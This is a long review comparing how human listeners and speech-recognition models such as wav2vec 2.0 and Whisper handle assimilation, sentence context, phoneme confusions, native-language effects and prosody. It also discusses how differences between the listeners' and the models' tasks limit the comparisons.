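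The simplest way to test the decoder explanation would be to have both models transcribe all 600 recordings from the restoration study. Gessinger and colleagues propose a similar check, counting errors in the letters for the target sounds. The items are isolated words, so neither model could use sentence context. If Whisper wrote the "m" correctly for the noisy version of "taxonomy" but not for that of "nastonomy", the decoder would be the likely source of the difference, since the encoder showed no such difference. The researcher would have to accept any reasonable spelling of a pseudoword. The researcher should also count how often Whisper replaced a pseudoword with a real word, because writing "taxonomy" for a damaged "nastonomy" would get the "m" right but would also be the clearest sign that Whisper had used its knowledge of words.

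## Does the meaning of the sentence affect what a model transcribes?

Knowing English words helps a listener recognize "cleam" as "clean", but it doesn't help with "I think a quick ru[m] picks you up", because "run" and "rum" are both words. The sound may not distinguish them either. In *The impact of strong assimilation on the perception of connected speech* (Gaskell and Snoeren, 2008), eight phoneticians listened to 36 strongly assimilated words as often as they liked. They picked the intended word 45 percent of the time, no better than guessing. In such cases, listeners have to rely on what the speaker is likely to mean.

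### How listeners use an earlier sentence

Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson tested this in their timed experiment with "run" and "rum" (*Lexical ambiguity resolution and spoken word recognition*, 2001). Psychologists call the method cross-modal priming, because a spoken word prepares listeners for a written one. Priming is how much faster listeners recognised the word on the screen after hearing "ru[m]" than after hearing a control sentence. It can show that they considered "run" even if they would have reported hearing "rum".

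Pouw and colleagues say that the written word appeared as "ru[m]" ended. In the examples in *Geskell and Marslen-Wilson* (2013), a blog post about the experiments, it appears a word or two later. The later timing is more plausible because the word after "ru[m]" affected the responses.

Listeners showed no priming for "run" when nothing earlier favoured it. After "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity", they responded to words like "run" about 20 milliseconds faster than in the control condition, but only if the next sound could have caused the assimilation. They were no faster when "does you good" came next.

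*A quick rum picks you up, but is it good for you?* (Gaskell, 2000) explains this with a single process that combines the sentence's meaning with the sound throughout. Meaning is usually the less reliable cue, so a clear sound outweighs it. The review in *Mapping spoken words to meaning* (Magnuson, 2017) likewise concludes that context can only rarely override the sound.

Gaskell and Snoeren used the same sentences in a task closer to transcription. Their 94 listeners heard a sentence and then chose between two written words, such as "run" and "rum". The speakers had always intended "rum", or its equivalent in the other pairs, but listeners chose words like "run" 36 percent of the time when they heard the sentence alone and 56 percent when an earlier sentence favoured "run". The rates would be lower for typical speech, because the researchers avoided recordings on which previous listeners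 had agreed.

The earlier sentence multiplied the odds of "run" over "rum" by about 2.3. If context always had this effect, it would raise a 2 percent chance of "run" to only about 4 percent. The same effect can therefore change many answers when the sound is ambiguous and almost none when it is clear.

The next sound also affected listeners' choices, with or without a helpful earlier sentence. When the researchers spliced "picks" onto a "rum" that the speaker had said before "does", listeners chose "run" 12 percentage points more often. The 2001 experiments without a helpful sentence did not show this effect, and Gaskell and Snoeren suspect that priming was too insensitive to detect it.

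### An earlier sentence makes no difference to wav2vec 2.0

Pouw and colleagues played the fine-tuned 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 the "quick ru[m]" sentences after silence, after a sentence that favoured "run", and after an unrelated sentence such as "We were impressed by her stylish delivery and intonation", with 38 recordings per condition. The model wrote the intended consonant equally often in all three contexts. Its average probability for that consonant was 0.14 after the sentence that favoured "run" and 0.17 after silence, so there was no sign of even a small shift towards "run".

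This rules out a strong effect, but it is weaker evidence against an effect as large as the one in people. The standard deviation was 0.30 in both conditions, about twice the average, so most of the probabilities must have been close to zero and a few much higher. If the model gave the /n/ a probability of 0.01 in 30 recordings, 0.5 in four and 0.9 in four, the average would be 0.16 and the standard deviation 0.30, close to the real figures. Multiplying the odds by 2.3 in every recording would raise this average only to 0.19, a difference that would be easy to miss with 38 recordings. Comparing the log odds of "n" and "m" for each recording would be a more sensitive test.

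Pouw and colleagues suggest that training does little to teach the model to use distant meaning. Nearby sounds are usually the best guide both for identifying a hidden stretch of sound and for choosing a letter for a frame, so a sentence spoken several seconds earlier would rarely improve the network's predictions. The network could learn much from words like "run" and "rum" only if they were often ambiguous.

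If this is the reason, a model trained to predict text, such as Whisper, should do better. By the time Whisper's decoder reaches "ru[m]", it has normally written out the earlier sentence and can use that text. But when Pouw and colleagues briefly checked Whisper, they found that the preceding context made no difference there either, though they give no figures.

The sentences may have been too subtle. Gaskell and Snoeren note that no single word in the helpful sentences had a strong association with the intended word. "Burst of activity" makes a run more plausible than a drink, but a model that had only learned which words tend to occur together might not benefit. A researcher could check this by giving a text-only language model both sentences and comparing the probabilities of "run" and "rum". If the earlier sentence didn't make "run" more likely there, it probably wouldn't in a speech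 recogniser's decoder either.

### Nearby grammar does affect the transcript

Wav2vec 2.0 can use other words in a sentence when it needs them to spell a word correctly. In French, *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same, so a transcriber has to tell singular from plural by another word, such as the article in *le livre* and *les livres*. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 such recordings to find where models use that information. In 720 of them, an article or similar word determined the spelling of a noun, and in most of the rest, a pronoun determined the spelling of a verb.

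They tested two 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 models fine-tuned on French and the base, small and medium versions of Whisper. One method, value zeroing, removes what a layer's attention heads take from the cue word (*les*) and measures how much the embedding of the target word (*livres*) changes. In the wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 53 languages, the cue influenced the target most in the middle layers, notably 10, 12 and 15. Probes could also identify the target word as singular or plural from its embedding, especially around layer 10. In Whisper medium's encoder, the cue had little more influence than in an untrained network, apart from a slight rise in some of the last six layers. Its influence was much stronger in the decoder.

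The researchers then removed the cue from the input and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct spelling fell:

| What the researchers removed | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| The sound of the cue word | Large drop | Little change |
| The cue word in the decoder's text | Not applicable (no decoder) | Large drop |
| Both | Not applicable | Large drop |

Whisper evidently gets the number of *livres* from the *les* it has already written. In this experiment, the researchers supplied the correct written *les* even when they had silenced the spoken one. In ordinary use, the sound still matters because Whisper would first have to recognise *les* from the recording, and a mistake there could lead to a second mistake in the noun.

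The experiment can't show how often the models get such spellings right, because Mohebbi and colleagues kept only recordings in which every model had transcribed both words correctly. It also doesn't show whether a model writes *les livres* because it has learned that plural articles go with plural nouns or because those two words often appeared together in its training data. Testing rare nouns would help to distinguish these explanations.

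The contrast with "run" and "rum" fits Pouw and colleagues' explanation. To transcribe French, a model must constantly choose between spellings that sound alike, usually based on a nearby word, whereas in English it seldom needs the previous sentence to identify a consonant. But the French models were also larger and had different training data, so training on homophones may not be the only reason for the difference.

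### Predictable and unpredictable sentences

The meaning and order of the earlier words in a sentence can make the last word easy to guess. *Accented sentence and word recognition* (Chen, Kwong and Creel, 2024) compared Whisper with 75 people on 300 sentences from 20 speakers, half of whom had a Mexican Spanish accent. A third of the sentences ended predictably, as in "The farmer milked the cows". The others ended less predictably, as in "The farmer milked the nose" or "The barmer milked the nose". The researchers also cut out the final words and played them alone as a baseline without context.

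Both Whisper and the listeners made fewer errors when the ending was predictable. Compared with isolated words, people made fewer errors only in predictable sentences, while Whisper made somewhat fewer in any sentence. Some of Whisper's gain therefore did not come from meaning. Chen and colleagues suggest that Whisper may have met few single-word recordings in training, or may need a longer stretch of sound than people do. An experimenter who compared only isolated words with whole sentences would have overestimated how much Whisper uses meaning. The published abstract gives no error rates, so the size of these effects is unknown.

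Missing context may also explain some of Whisper's errors on words such as "peel" and "pill" in the speech-timing study. The error rate was more than double the 5 to 10 percent that Tuttösí and colleagues had expected, and they suggest that their test sentences gave too little context to identify the words.

A newer benchmark, *HearInContext* (2026), also tests the effect of earlier conversation. It gives models the same recording with no context, unrelated context, an explicit hint that contains the correct word, or an implicit hint that supports its meaning without naming any of the candidates. Many recent recognisers accept background text, and a model can do well with an explicit hint by copying a word from it. Only the implicit condition resembles the "burst of activity" example. The benchmark finds a gap between how models use the two kinds of hint, but also shows that their use of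 implicit context can improve. An inability to use meaning across sentences is therefore probably not a fixed limit of speech recognisers.

In a pun, the speaker may intend the less expected word. *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tested the recogniser Qwen3-ASR on Mandarin wordplay. The model got 17.0 percent of the target characters wrong when a pun's two readings sounded identical and 11.6 percent when they only sounded similar. The small differences in sound may have helped, but the two sets also contained different jokes.

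### Do stronger language models override the sound?

Better knowledge of language could make a recogniser more like a human listener, who uses meaning when the sound is unclear. But it could also make the recogniser ignore sounds that a listener would have heard correctly, as when Whisper transcribed "white lice" as "white rice". Finding out whether Whisper is more prone to this error than people are would require testing people on the same recordings.

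*MondegreensEval* has the same limitation. It is a small submission by one researcher, with a single synthetic voice and no human listeners. In the heaviest noise, Whisper medium replaced the spoken phrase with the more familiar one in 20.5 percent of recordings, more than twice its rate without noise. Large-v3, the biggest model, did so in 17.9 percent. Wav2vec 2.0 fell to 0.5 percent only because its transcripts had become too garbled to count as either phrase.

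The benchmark also claims that Whisper gives the familiar phrase a higher probability than the spoken one in 72 to 80 percent of pairs, even without noise. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Whisper writes the wrong phrase less than 9 percent of the time. The familiar phrases may score higher simply because they have fewer or more common tokens. A fairer test would also play the familiar phrase and measure how much the difference between the two probabilities changes with the audio.

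Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, measured reliance on sound directly. They replaced the audio of a word with silence and compared the model's probability for that word before and after, supplying the correct preceding text each time. For a word with $K$ tokens, the score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\log\frac{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\,x)}{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\,\tilde{x})}$$

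where $b_t$ is a token of the word, $b_{<t}$ the text before it, $x$ the original recording and $\tilde{x}$ the edited one. If a one-token word falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its probability was 1.5 times as high with the sound. The researchers counted any factor of 2 or less as weak reliance.

By this measure, 33 to 49 percent of the single words that six recent models transcribed correctly depended only weakly on their own audio (36 percent for Whisper large-v3). When the models transcribed the edited recordings freely, they still wrote 69 to 96 percent of the weakly dependent words and target phrases, depending on the model and the recordings.

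Larger models didn't consistently rely less on the sound. The figure for Voxtral Small, a general-purpose speech language model with 24.3 billion parameters, was 38 percent, close to that of Whisper, which has 1.5 billion. MERaLiON-3-ASR, with 3.3 billion, had the highest figure, 49 percent. Reliance on sound was also almost unrelated to word error rate.

These words were correct, so context had not overridden the sound. People can also guess many missing words from the rest of a sentence, and Sailor and colleagues didn't test how many of these words people would have guessed. A test can detect overriding only if the sound and the context favor different words.

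The "rum" experiments do create that conflict, and in them people departed further from the sound than the models did. Gaskell and Snoeren's listeners chose "run" more often after a sentence that supported it, even though the speaker had said "rum". Such sentences didn't affect wav2vec 2.0 or, in the brief check, Whisper. So the available evidence doesn't support the general claim that models with more knowledge of language override the sound more than listeners do. It also gives little reason to think that adding such knowledge is enough to make models use meaning as listeners do.

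Gaskell and Snoeren's recordings would allow a more direct comparison. A researcher could play them to several sizes of Whisper and to newer speech language models, after a helpful sentence, an unrelated sentence or no sentence, and compare the probabilities each model assigns to "run" and "rum". If a helpful sentence multiplied a model's odds of "run" by about 2.3, the model would be using context as much as the listeners did. A much larger increase, especially for recordings that nearly everyone hears as "rum", would show that the model gives meaning too much weight.

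## Do models confuse the same sounds as listeners do?

An experiment on a single cue, such as the [p] in "clea[m] pan", covers only a few speech sounds. For a broader comparison, researchers play hundreds of different sounds to people and models and check whether both make the same mistakes.

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that a model works like a listener. Suppose listeners and a model each identify 80 of 100 recordings correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will get only about 4 of the same recordings wrong. If the same recordings are hard for both, they could share all 20 mistakes. The kind of mistake matters too. Millet and Dunbar (2020) point out in *Perceptimatic* that mistaking a chimpanzee for a hippo is worse than mistaking it for a marmoset.

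It is stronger evidence if the same sounds are hard for both models and listeners, but this comparison needs a baseline, because a mumbled recording is hard for almost any system. Researchers therefore check whether a model predicts listeners' mistakes better than simple acoustic measurements do. These are usually MFCCs, short lists of numbers that summarise the spectrum of each brief stretch of sound and are computed without any learning.

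### Is X closer to A or to B?

In an ABX task, a listener hears three recordings, A, B and X, and says whether X is more like A or B. A and B differ in one speech sound, as "sake" and "soak" do. X is a new recording of one of them, so there is a correct answer. Like embedding similarity, the task works even on models that have only had pretraining.

To run the task on a model, the researcher compares the embeddings of the recordings. Because recordings differ in length, a method called dynamic time warping pairs up their frames in order, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. Dividing that total by the number of frames in the longer recording gives the distance $d$. The model's score is

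$$\delta = d(\text{other}, X) - d(\text{target}, X)$$

where the target is the recording that matches X. The model is correct if $\delta$ is positive.

In this invented example, A is "sake", B is "soak", and X is "sake" in another voice. Each has only five frames, which pair up one to one. The distances between A and X are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.5, so $d$ is 0.30. The distances between B and X are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 2.2, so $d$ is 0.44. The score is 0.44 − 0.30, or 0.14, which is positive, so the model has correctly matched X to "sake".

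A larger $\delta$ means that the model separates the two sounds more clearly, so listeners should find that triplet easier if they resemble the model. Researchers test this with a regression on each listener's answers:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(b_0 + b_1\,\delta)$$

$\Phi$ uses the normal curve to turn any number into a probability. If $b_0$ is 0.5 and $b_1$ is 3, a listener should be right 82 percent of the time on the "sake" triplet and 69 percent of the time on a triplet with a $\delta$ of zero. The real regressions also account for differences between participants, the position of the triplet in the experiment, and whether the right answer was A or B.

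The log-likelihood measures the fit by summing the log probabilities that the regression gave to the listeners' actual answers. For the "sake" triplet, a correct answer adds −0.20 and a wrong one −1.72. A total closer to zero means the model's distances predict the listeners' answers better. The model doesn't have to be as accurate as the listeners, because $b_0$ and $b_1$ adjust for the overall difference in accuracy.

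### An accurate recogniser that predicted listeners badly

*The Perceptimatic English Benchmark for Speech Perception Models* (Millet and Dunbar, 2020) tested 91 American English listeners on 5,202 triplets of recordings (A, B and X) cut from English and French audiobooks. Each recording was three speech sounds long, and only the middle sound differed between A and B. A and B came from one speaker and X from another, so listeners couldn't rely on the voice.

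The researchers compared the listeners with several systems. DeepSpeech had learned to transcribe speech in English letters. A multilingual network had learned to label the speech sounds of 17 other languages. A Gaussian mixture model had sorted 25-millisecond stretches of English speech into several hundred clusters without labels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | English sounds | French sounds |
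|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 79.5 | 76.7 |
| DeepSpeech | 89.5 | 80.2 |
| Multilingual network | 88.9 | 88.5 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 88.3 | 82.0 |
| MFCCs | 78.6 | 78.3 |

The mixture model and the multilingual network were the best at predicting listeners' individual answers. MFCCs came closest to the listeners' accuracy but were much worse at predicting individual answers, with a log-likelihood 204 units lower than the mixture model's. DeepSpeech was more accurate than the listeners, but its log-likelihood was 249 units lower than the mixture model's.

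DeepSpeech also lost 9.3 percentage points on the French sounds, compared with 2.8 for the listeners. Millet and Dunbar conclude that the model had become too specialised in telling English phonemes apart. They add that its training on letters may have taught it similarities that exist only in spelling.

*Perceptimatic* added 93 French listeners and reported each group's results only for its own language. An older recogniser without a neural network, trained to identify the phonemes of the language, was right on about 92 percent of the triplets, but it too was unexpectedly poor at predicting the listeners' responses.

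The recordings may have contributed to these results. Listeners had trouble with some French triplets that contrasted /f/ with the vowel of *rue* ("street"), although these sounds should be very easy to tell apart. Millet and Dunbar suspect that differences in the surrounding sounds affected the answers. Listeners may also have compared acoustic details instead of phonemes, because the snippets were short and followed each other closely. That would favour systems that preserve such details, such as the mixture model.

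### wav2vec 2.0 predicts hard recordings better than hard phonemes

*Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?* (Millet and Dunbar, 2022) extended the comparison to wav2vec 2.0. It used the responses of 259 French speakers and 280 English speakers to 662 pairs of sounds from six languages.

They pretrained three kinds of network on 600 hours of French or 600 hours of English, without transcripts:

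- wav2vec 2.0, in the 12-layer version
- HuBERT, which has nearly the same design but learns by assigning frames, including hidden ones, to clusters of similar sounds
- contrastive predictive coding (CPC), a smaller network that learns to predict the next stretch of sound from the preceding ones

For comparison, they trained DeepSpeech on the same recordings to output phonemes instead of letters. They also pretrained the three networks on sounds other than speech.

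On individual triplets, wav2vec 2.0 predicted English listeners about as well as DeepSpeech did, and French listeners somewhat better. HuBERT and CPC generally did about as well. But when the researchers averaged over all the triplets for each pair of phonemes and ranked the pairs by difficulty, DeepSpeech's ranking was the closest to the listeners', and all three self-supervised networks did worse than MFCCs. Versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT pretrained on more speech did slightly better, but still worse than MFCCs.

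Millet and Dunbar conclude that these networks capture how hard people find a particular recording, but not which pairs of phonemes they consistently find hard. An English speaker who confuses two French vowels may do so in many words and voices, whereas the difficulty for wav2vec 2.0 seems to depend more on the particular recording.

DeepSpeech's good result contrasts with the 2020 result. To find out why, the researchers trained another version on ordinary spelling, and its distances matched the listeners less well than those of the version trained on phonemes. The poor match in 2020 therefore doesn't apply to accurate recognisers in general. Wav2vec 2.0 is also usually fine-tuned to write letters, which could make it less like listeners in this respect, but the 2022 study tested it only after pretraining.

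Networks trained on speech predicted listeners' responses better on every measure than the same networks pretrained on other sounds. The networks pretrained on other sounds were also consistently worse than MFCCs.

### Does a model have a native language?

Listeners' mistakes depend on their native language. Japanese speakers often confuse "right" with "light", and English speakers have trouble telling *rue* from *roue* ("wheel").

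To test whether a model's training language affects it as a native language affects listeners, Millet and Dunbar calculated two differences for each pair of sounds. One was the French listeners' accuracy minus the English listeners' accuracy. The other was the average $\delta$ of the French-trained model minus that of the English-trained model, after putting both on the same scale. If a model acquires a native language as people do, the two differences should correlate. For example, the French-trained model should distinguish *rue* from *roue* better than the English-trained model does.

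Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT showed very little of this effect. CPC did about as well as DeepSpeech on all the sounds together, but much worse on a set of vowels chosen to bring out differences between the two groups. The researchers suggest that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn a "universal" way of representing speech that is much the same whichever language they train on.

However, *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) found that wav2vec 2.0 distinguished the sounds of its training language more accurately than those of the other language, just as 386 French and English listeners did better with their native language. A model can therefore have an overall native-language advantage without confusing the same foreign sounds as people do.

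In *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities*, Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues (2024) found the same combination with Hindi. They trained probes on the embeddings of English and Hindi wav2vec 2.0 models. The Hindi model was 10 percent more accurate on Hindi sounds, and the English model was 3 percent more accurate on English sounds.

They then looked at three kinds of contrast between Hindi consonants. English speakers who learn Hindi have the most trouble with place of articulation, which distinguishes a /t/ made against the teeth from one made with the tongue curled back. They also have trouble with voicing, but little with aspiration, the puff of air after some consonants. Both models did well on place and voicing. They differed most on aspiration, where the Hindi model's accuracy was 25 percent higher. The English model therefore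 had the most trouble with aspiration, which English speakers find the easiest of the three.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The Hindi model started from the English one, so it was more like a bilingual speaker. The probes were also trained on up to 67 labelled Hindi examples per sound, so they could detect a small but consistent difference that an untrained English listener would miss and that would barely affect the distances in an ABX task.

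One possible reason models differ from people is that people sort foreign sounds into the phonemes of their own language. *Predicting non-native speech perception using the Perceptual Assimilation Model* (2022) tested this idea with French and English speakers and 61 vowels from six languages. The phonemes people assigned the vowels to were a better predictor than wav2vec 2.0 of which vowels they could tell apart. This fits the finding that wav2vec 2.0 predicts difficult recordings better than difficult phonemes.

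Wav2vec 2.0 also copes well with sounds that are rare in its pretraining data. In *Pretrained self-supervised speech models can recognize unseen consonants*, Taguchi, Le Ferrand and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it and HuBERT on two southern African languages with many click consonants. Both models recognised the clicks more accurately than the other sounds. This fits the idea of a universal representation, but the fine-tuning data included clicks, so the result doesn't show how the pretrained versions would compare with someone hearing clicks for the first time.

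### What a network can distinguish before it hears speech

Infants can distinguish many speech sounds before they have learned much of a language. In *Modeling the initial state of early phonetic learning in infants*, Poli, Schatz and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model should also start with some of this ability. They pretrained CPC on 500 hours of animal calls, vehicles, rain and other sounds, after removing any speech. The pretrained model was 92.4 percent accurate on English and Japanese ABX triplets, compared with 62.3 percent for a network with random weights.

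A high ABX score is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned anything about speech. But the score also depends on the test. In Millet and Dunbar's 2022 study, CPC trained on non-speech sounds reached only about 75 percent on the audiobook triplets. X came from a different speaker from A and B in that study, whereas Poli and colleagues used one speaker for all three recordings. Recognising a sound in a new voice is harder, which probably explains part of the gap, though the training data also differed.

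Poli and colleagues then trained their networks on up to 500 hours of English or Japanese. The networks became more accurate on both languages, but improved more on the one they were trained on. After 500 hours, the native networks' error rate was 16.5 percent lower than that of non-native networks if they had started from random weights, and 11.9 percent lower if they had first been trained on non-speech sounds.

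The researchers also compared how the networks and infants learn over time. At 6 to 8 months, infants learning English and infants learning Japanese distinguish /r/ from /l/ about equally well. By 10 to 12 months, the English learners have improved and the Japanese learners seem to have got worse, although the decline was statistically significant in only one of the two studies the researchers cite. The Japanese network that started from random weights got better at distinguishing the two sounds. The one trained first on non-speech sounds stayed at about the same level, which is closer to the Japanese infants' pattern. A decline appeared only when the researchers trained a network on English before Japanese, which is not how Japanese infants learn.

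People who start learning a second language later learn its sounds less well, and children who stop hearing their first language early are more likely to forget it. Psychologists call these critical-period effects. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, looked for them in HuBERT, using recordings of parents talking to young children as training data. They trained it on one language for 5,000 to 120,000 steps, then on another for 120,000 steps, and measured its accuracy on English triplets.

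The results were nearly the opposite of the human pattern. When English came second, starting it later left accuracy the same or improved it. When English came first, models trained on it for longer lost more accuracy after training switched to another language, while models with very little English training improved. A model with little English has less to forget, which may explain part of that difference. Koga and colleagues conclude that critical periods aren't an inevitable result of learning from statistics and may depend on biological changes in the brain.

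People who start a second language in early childhood often become as proficient as native speakers, but even the models that switched to English earliest never became as accurate as models trained only on English. The study measured accuracy over all the English triplets together, so it can't show whether a model that learned Japanese first confuses /r/ with /l/ as Japanese speakers do.

### Stress, pitch accent and tone

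Some words have the same phonemes and differ only in prosody, such as stress or pitch. *Prosodic ABX* (Sun, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs in English, Japanese and Mandarin. English "subject" is stressed on the first syllable as a noun and on the second as a verb. Japanese *ame* means "rain" or "candy" depending on its pitch accent, and Mandarin *ma* means "mother" or "horse" depending on its tone.

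They tested native speakers of each language and 17 self-supervised models, including versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and used each model's best layer. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent.

| Contrast | Word or syllable pairs | Listeners | Listeners' error rate | Models' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English stress | 15 | 33 | 29% | 26% for the worst model |
| Japanese pitch accent | 23 | 18 | 9% | 19% for the best model |
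| Mandarin tone | 2,310 (people heard a selection) | 15 | 2% | 5% for the best model |

Every model did better than people on English stress but worse on the Japanese and Mandarin tests. Choosing each model's best layer after seeing the results gives the models a slight advantage, so it can't explain why they did worse in those two languages.

A HuBERT model trained on Mandarin did best overall, with one layer within 0.4 percentage points of the lowest error rate in each of the three languages. Evidently, a model does not need to be trained on English to do well on English stress.

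For the English words, the researchers also compared error rates on each pair. The models' error rates correlated with the listeners' at 0.94, so the same pairs were hard for both. However, there were only 15 pairs, and in four of them the unstressed vowel is weakened as well. In "conduct", for example, the first vowel sounds different in the noun and the verb. People and models generally did best on these four pairs, which could account for much of the correlation. The correlation among the other 11 would show whether models and listeners also agree when stress changes only pitch, length and loudness.

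The models did better when they processed the whole Japanese sentence instead of the word alone, with a median improvement of 9.4 percentage points. The improvement tended to be larger in later layers, which have had more opportunity to bring in information from the rest of the sentence.

### Comparing mistakes in non-words

The ABX task shows whether people can tell two sounds apart, but not what they think they heard. Elbanna and McDermott played people synthesised non-words and asked them to type what they heard. They used non-words, which followed English phonotactics, so that listeners' vocabulary would help them less. A program converted the typed answers into phonemes so that the researchers could compare them with the phonemes in the recordings.

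The result is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each phoneme in the recordings and a column for each phoneme in the answers. The diagonal shows how often people got each phoneme right, and the other cells show which phonemes they heard instead. Elbanna and McDermott describe it as the first complete phoneme confusion matrix for people.

They ran the same test on PARROT, a network they had trained on 7.5 million utterances. It begins with a simulation of the inner ear, followed by convolutional layers and then recurrent layers. The recurrent layers carry information along the recording in both directions. One version of the network outputs letters and the other outputs phonemes.

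People got 31 percent of the phonemes wrong, while the phoneme version of the network got 33 percent wrong and the letter version 35 percent. Comparing individual phonemes is more informative. The researchers used $d'$, which accounts for false reports of a phoneme as well as correct ones, to measure how well people and the network recognised each phoneme. People's values correlated with the network's at 0.93 for the phoneme version and 0.97 for the letter version.

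The letter version may have matched people better because people also answered in letters. English spelling is ambiguous ("oo" stands for different vowels in "food" and "book"), so converting people's answers to phonemes can introduce errors that look like mishearings. If the letter version's answers went through the same conversion, they would contain similar errors. DeepSpeech, by contrast, matched people better when it had learned phonemes, but those people were comparing sounds rather than spelling them.

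The network also tended to make the same substitutions as people. Elbanna and McDermott (2024), in *Artificial Neural Networks Generate Human-like Continuous Speech Perception*, reported correlations of 0.91 for consonant confusions and 0.87 for vowel confusions in an earlier version. If these correlations include correct answers, they can be high simply because the network and the listeners were both usually right. The later analysis therefore separated correct answers from confusions, and the correlations were also strong for confusions alone.

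To find out how much this depended on context, the researchers trained a version without the recurrent layers, and it matched people less closely. They also trained versions that received only past or only future sound. The version with access to both matched people most closely.

Because of coarticulation, the start of a vowel helps to identify the consonant before it. Listeners who type an answer after the non-word has finished can use that information. A network that only receives past sound has to identify the consonant without the vowel, so it may confuse consonants that people can easily tell apart.

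Elbanna and McDermott take this as evidence that people combine information from both directions. But the version with access to both was also more accurate, and less accurate networks make extra mistakes that people don't, so accuracy alone could explain some of the better match. A network with access only to past sound can still resemble people in some ways. *DeepSpeech models show Human-like Performance and Processing of Cochlear Implant Inputs* (2024) reports that DeepSpeech2, which processes sound in order, reproduced the phoneme confusions of people with normal hearing and people with cochlear implants in noise.

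## What can be concluded when the model and the listeners do different tasks?

Elbanna and McDermott had people and a network both write down non-words. Most researchers who reuse a listening experiment don't have the advantage of matching tasks. In the assimilation experiments, listeners pressed a button to say whether a sentence contained "clean", or whether a word on a screen was real, while wav2vec 2.0 transcribed whole sentences.

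Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who cheats and does well without knowing the subject, and another who knows it but does badly because of nerves. According to the paper, researchers who study language models often warn against reading too much into a success, but almost never against reading too much into a failure. A difference between the model's task and the listeners' task can lead researchers to make either mistake.

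### Finding a word or writing a sentence

In Darcy and colleagues' experiment, the listeners heard "clean" on its own before the sentence, so they knew which word to listen for. Wav2vec 2.0 received only the sentence. Pouw and colleagues report that the model generally compensated more often than the listeners, and suggest that comparing the two recordings may have made the listeners notice small differences in sound, or that the listeners relied less on their knowledge of words. We can't tell from the percentages alone which explanation is right.

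Listeners' percentages also depend on how readily they say "yes". In an invented example, a listener's impression of how well a sentence matches "clean" varies from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 1. This impression averages 0 for "clea[m] spoon", 1 for "clea[m] pan" and 3 for an unchanged "clean fork". The listener says "yes" whenever it is above a threshold.

| | Strict threshold (1.5) | Lenient threshold (0.5) |
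|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to "clea[m] spoon" | 7% | 31% |
| "Yes" to "clea[m] pan" | 31% | 69% |
| "Yes" to "clean fork" | 93% | 99% |
| Compensation index | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The listener hears the same thing in both columns, but the lenient threshold doubles the compensation index. An index of 0.61 for wav2vec 2.0's transcripts therefore can't show whether the model compensates more or less than people do.

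The order of the conditions doesn't depend on the threshold. Both listeners and wav2vec 2.0 recovered "clean" and similar words more often when the next sound could have caused the change, so we can reasonably conclude that the next sound affects both. An effect that is present in one condition and absent or reversed in another is also informative, as when English listeners compensated mainly for place and French listeners mainly for voicing.

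A change in the size of an effect is harder to interpret. A viable context raised wav2vec 2.0's compensation rates less when the altered word was a real one, such as "rum", but the rates were also much lower for such words. In the table, the difference between "pan" and "spoon" falls from 38 to 24 percentage points just because the strict listener says "no" more often.

The measure $d'$, which Samuel used for phonemic restoration, can correct for a difference in threshold. Here it would be $z$ of the rate before "pan" minus $z$ of the rate before "spoon". This is 1 for both thresholds, and about 0.9 for wav2vec 2.0, whose rates are 75 and 40 percent. The correction assumes that the impressions are normally distributed with equal variance. That may not be true of a network's transcripts, but $d'$ is still a better basis for comparison than the raw percentages.

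### Reaction times and letter probabilities

In the priming experiment with "run" and "rum", a helpful earlier sentence helped people recognise words like "run" about 20 milliseconds faster. No formula converts 20 milliseconds into a probability of the letter "n". The zero points don't correspond either, because the priming effect was negative without a helpful sentence and a probability can't be negative. Pouw and colleagues therefore compare only which conditions increase each measure. The helpful sentence increased priming in people but did not increase compensation in wav2vec 2.0.

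Comparing the model with listeners is fair only if both measures can detect a small effect. Priming can detect a word that the listener considered but rejected, whereas a transcript shows only the word the model chose. The probability the model gives to the intended consonant is therefore more comparable to priming. That probability did not rise, which makes it somewhat more credible that the model differs from people.

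People also responded to the written word soon after hearing "ru[m]", before the sentence had finished, while wav2vec 2.0 had processed the whole recording. A researcher could make the comparison fairer by cutting off the model's recording at the point where the written word appeared.

People's results can also depend on the task. Without a helpful earlier sentence, the next sound affected which of two written words listeners chose, but it did not affect priming. Wav2vec 2.0 compensated slightly more in viable contexts, as did the listeners who chose between words.

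### People can recognise speech that they can't transcribe

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, showed how much the choice of task can matter. They studied adversarial speech, sound that a recogniser transcribes as words but people reportedly hear as meaningless noise. In an earlier study, no listener could transcribe it. Lepori and Firestone gave people easier tasks, each with two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

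| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips contains speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Choose the missing word, with the options hidden until the clip ends | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken arithmetic problem | 64.6% |

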